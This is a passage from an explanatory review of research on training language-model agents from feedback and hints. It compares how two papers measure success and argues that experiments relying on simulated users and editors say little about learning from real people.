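Although 38.7% is higher than HINT's 34.9%, it doesn't show that predicting responses is better than writing diagnoses, because the two papers measure success differently. Guo and colleagues count a task as a success if any of four attempts succeeds, while Liu, Zhang and colleagues average over the four. Several of the comparison figures, including the 27.2% and 30.4%, are nevertheless identical in both papers, so the second paper isn't independent confirmation that raw responses help only a little.

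### How much of this involves people?

Very few of the instructions in these experiments came from people. People provided InstructGPT's demonstrations and the comparisons that Swamy and colleagues used, but comparisons are ratings rather than instructions. Language models played the users in OpenClaw-RL and the editors in Misra and colleagues' study. In the four studies of hindsight, the hints came from a model or from the environment, and the customers in the simulated shop were also language models.

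Simulated users are a poor guide to how quickly an agent would learn from a person. OpenClaw-RL's simulated student asked for a revision every time an answer looked AI-written. A real student might fix the formatting himself, give up, or say "this isn't great", which gives the agent a rating but no instruction. Hints would then be even rarer than in the simulation.

A person's preferences can also be harder to satisfy than a rule about length or bold text. Someone may want short emails to colleagues and long ones to clients without ever saying so. The hidden preferences in Misra and colleagues' study did vary with the type of text, but the simulated editor had them in writing and could consult them every time. The researchers acknowledge that real users may not know all their preferences, and they list a study with people as future work.
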